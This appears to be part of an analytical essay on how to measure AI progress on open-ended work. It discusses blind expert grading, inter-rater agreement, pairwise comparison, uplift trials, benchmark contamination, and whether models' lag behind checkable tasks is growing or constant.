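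*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) cites Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. This is a large gain in eight months, but we can't calculate a growth rate from a starting score of zero, and that score doesn't show how close GPT-5.4 came to completing the tasks. The two scores also appear to come from different versions of the benchmark. Even the best models still failed most of the tasks, and when Epoch AI tried six of the best models on its own tasks, none met the standard of an employee.

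### Ways to grade open-ended work

The most direct method is to have experts grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. This keeps their opinions of AI from affecting the grades, unless a model's writing style gives it away. Grading this way is expensive, since 60,000 grades like those in the worker study would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each. The graders' standards may also rise as they get used to better work, which would hide some of the progress.

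Experts also disagree with one another. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two graders who each accept 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 80% of answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Measuring kappa requires at least two grades for the same answer, which doubles the grading work. The worker study had only about one grade per answer. LMCA compares models with a single reference rater, so a model that disagrees with that rater may sometimes be right.

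Random grading errors make progress look slower. If graders mark a fifth of correct answers wrong and a fifth of wrong answers correct, a model with a true success rate of 30% will score 38%, while one with a true rate of 50% will score 50%. The measured gain is then 12 points instead of 20. This could explain part of the apparent gap in progress between checkable and open-ended work, since programs usually grade more consistently than people do.

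Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than grading one. Text Arena, a website where people compare models' writing side by side, uses this method, and Todd reports steady improvement among the best models there. Each vote costs little, but a ranking needs a great many, and voters may favour an answer's style over its accuracy. The votes also show only which answer is better, so both models could be useless. Comparing models with people solves that problem. Mertens and colleagues cite Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), who compared models' output with human work from 44 occupations. This costs more because somebody has to pay people to do the work first.

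Trials can measure whether people work faster or better with a model, which avoids grading the model's output separately. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours of active work making a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so the more skilled people couldn't all choose the newer model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Each result takes a day of a skilled person's time, and a trial with a single task can't show whether the gain applies to other work. The pilot also measured success by the script's speed, which a program can check. A trial of open-ended work would still need people to judge the results.

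Any of these methods can measure the wrong thing. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the people whom METR timed spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers, so their times partly measured how clear the instructions were. Nguyen and Fithian's diagnostic plots can reveal some problems of this kind, but only for tasks with reliable human times.

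Technical limits can also distort a result. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested models on LMCA with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off most answers from one Qwen model mid-reasoning. The test had to be rerun with a higher limit, on fewer than half of the critiques. Another check is whether a test's scores predict success at real work, but that requires a trustworthy measure of such success. There are hardly any such measures for choosing research questions or judging philosophical arguments.

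### A widening gap or a constant delay?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but doubt that tests of checkable tasks can show how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first results from CRUX, a project that tests models on long, messy tasks, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The first round shows that a gap exists, but more rounds are needed to tell whether it is growing.

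Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, and argues that people mistake this lag for slow improvement. Todd's reasons are that most work can be checked eventually, so the usual training methods still apply but take longer, and that skills models learn on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Todd accepts that research taste (choosing good problems and experiments), conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

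Some of Todd's evidence is indirect. One benchmark measures research taste by how well a model designs experiments to improve another AI system with limited computing power. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026, but the benchmark works only because a program can measure the improvement. It doesn't test the harder skill of choosing which problems are worth studying. Todd also reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books earned about 10% of revenue. That is a rapid rise from almost nothing in 2023, but these books earned less than half as much on average as other books. Sales also depend on price and marketing, so they are a poor measure of how well models write.

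The two views can describe the same data. For example, the length of the tasks that models can do might double every six months in both kinds of work, with models two years behind on open-ended work.

| | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 4 minutes | 56 minutes |
| One year later | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Two years later | 16 hours | 1 hour | 15 hours |

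The difference in hours keeps growing, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, while the delay stays at two years, as Todd would expect. They disagree only if the delay is changing. Finding out whether it is requires results on open-ended work from several years, judged to the same standard.

Models can also lag behind on some kinds of work for reasons unrelated to scoring. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly.

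The best evidence on whether the delay is changing is Todd's LMCA results, which cover three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd describes the improvement as rapid but steady, so the results suggest that progress on this one kind of open-ended work is fast, but not that it is speeding up.
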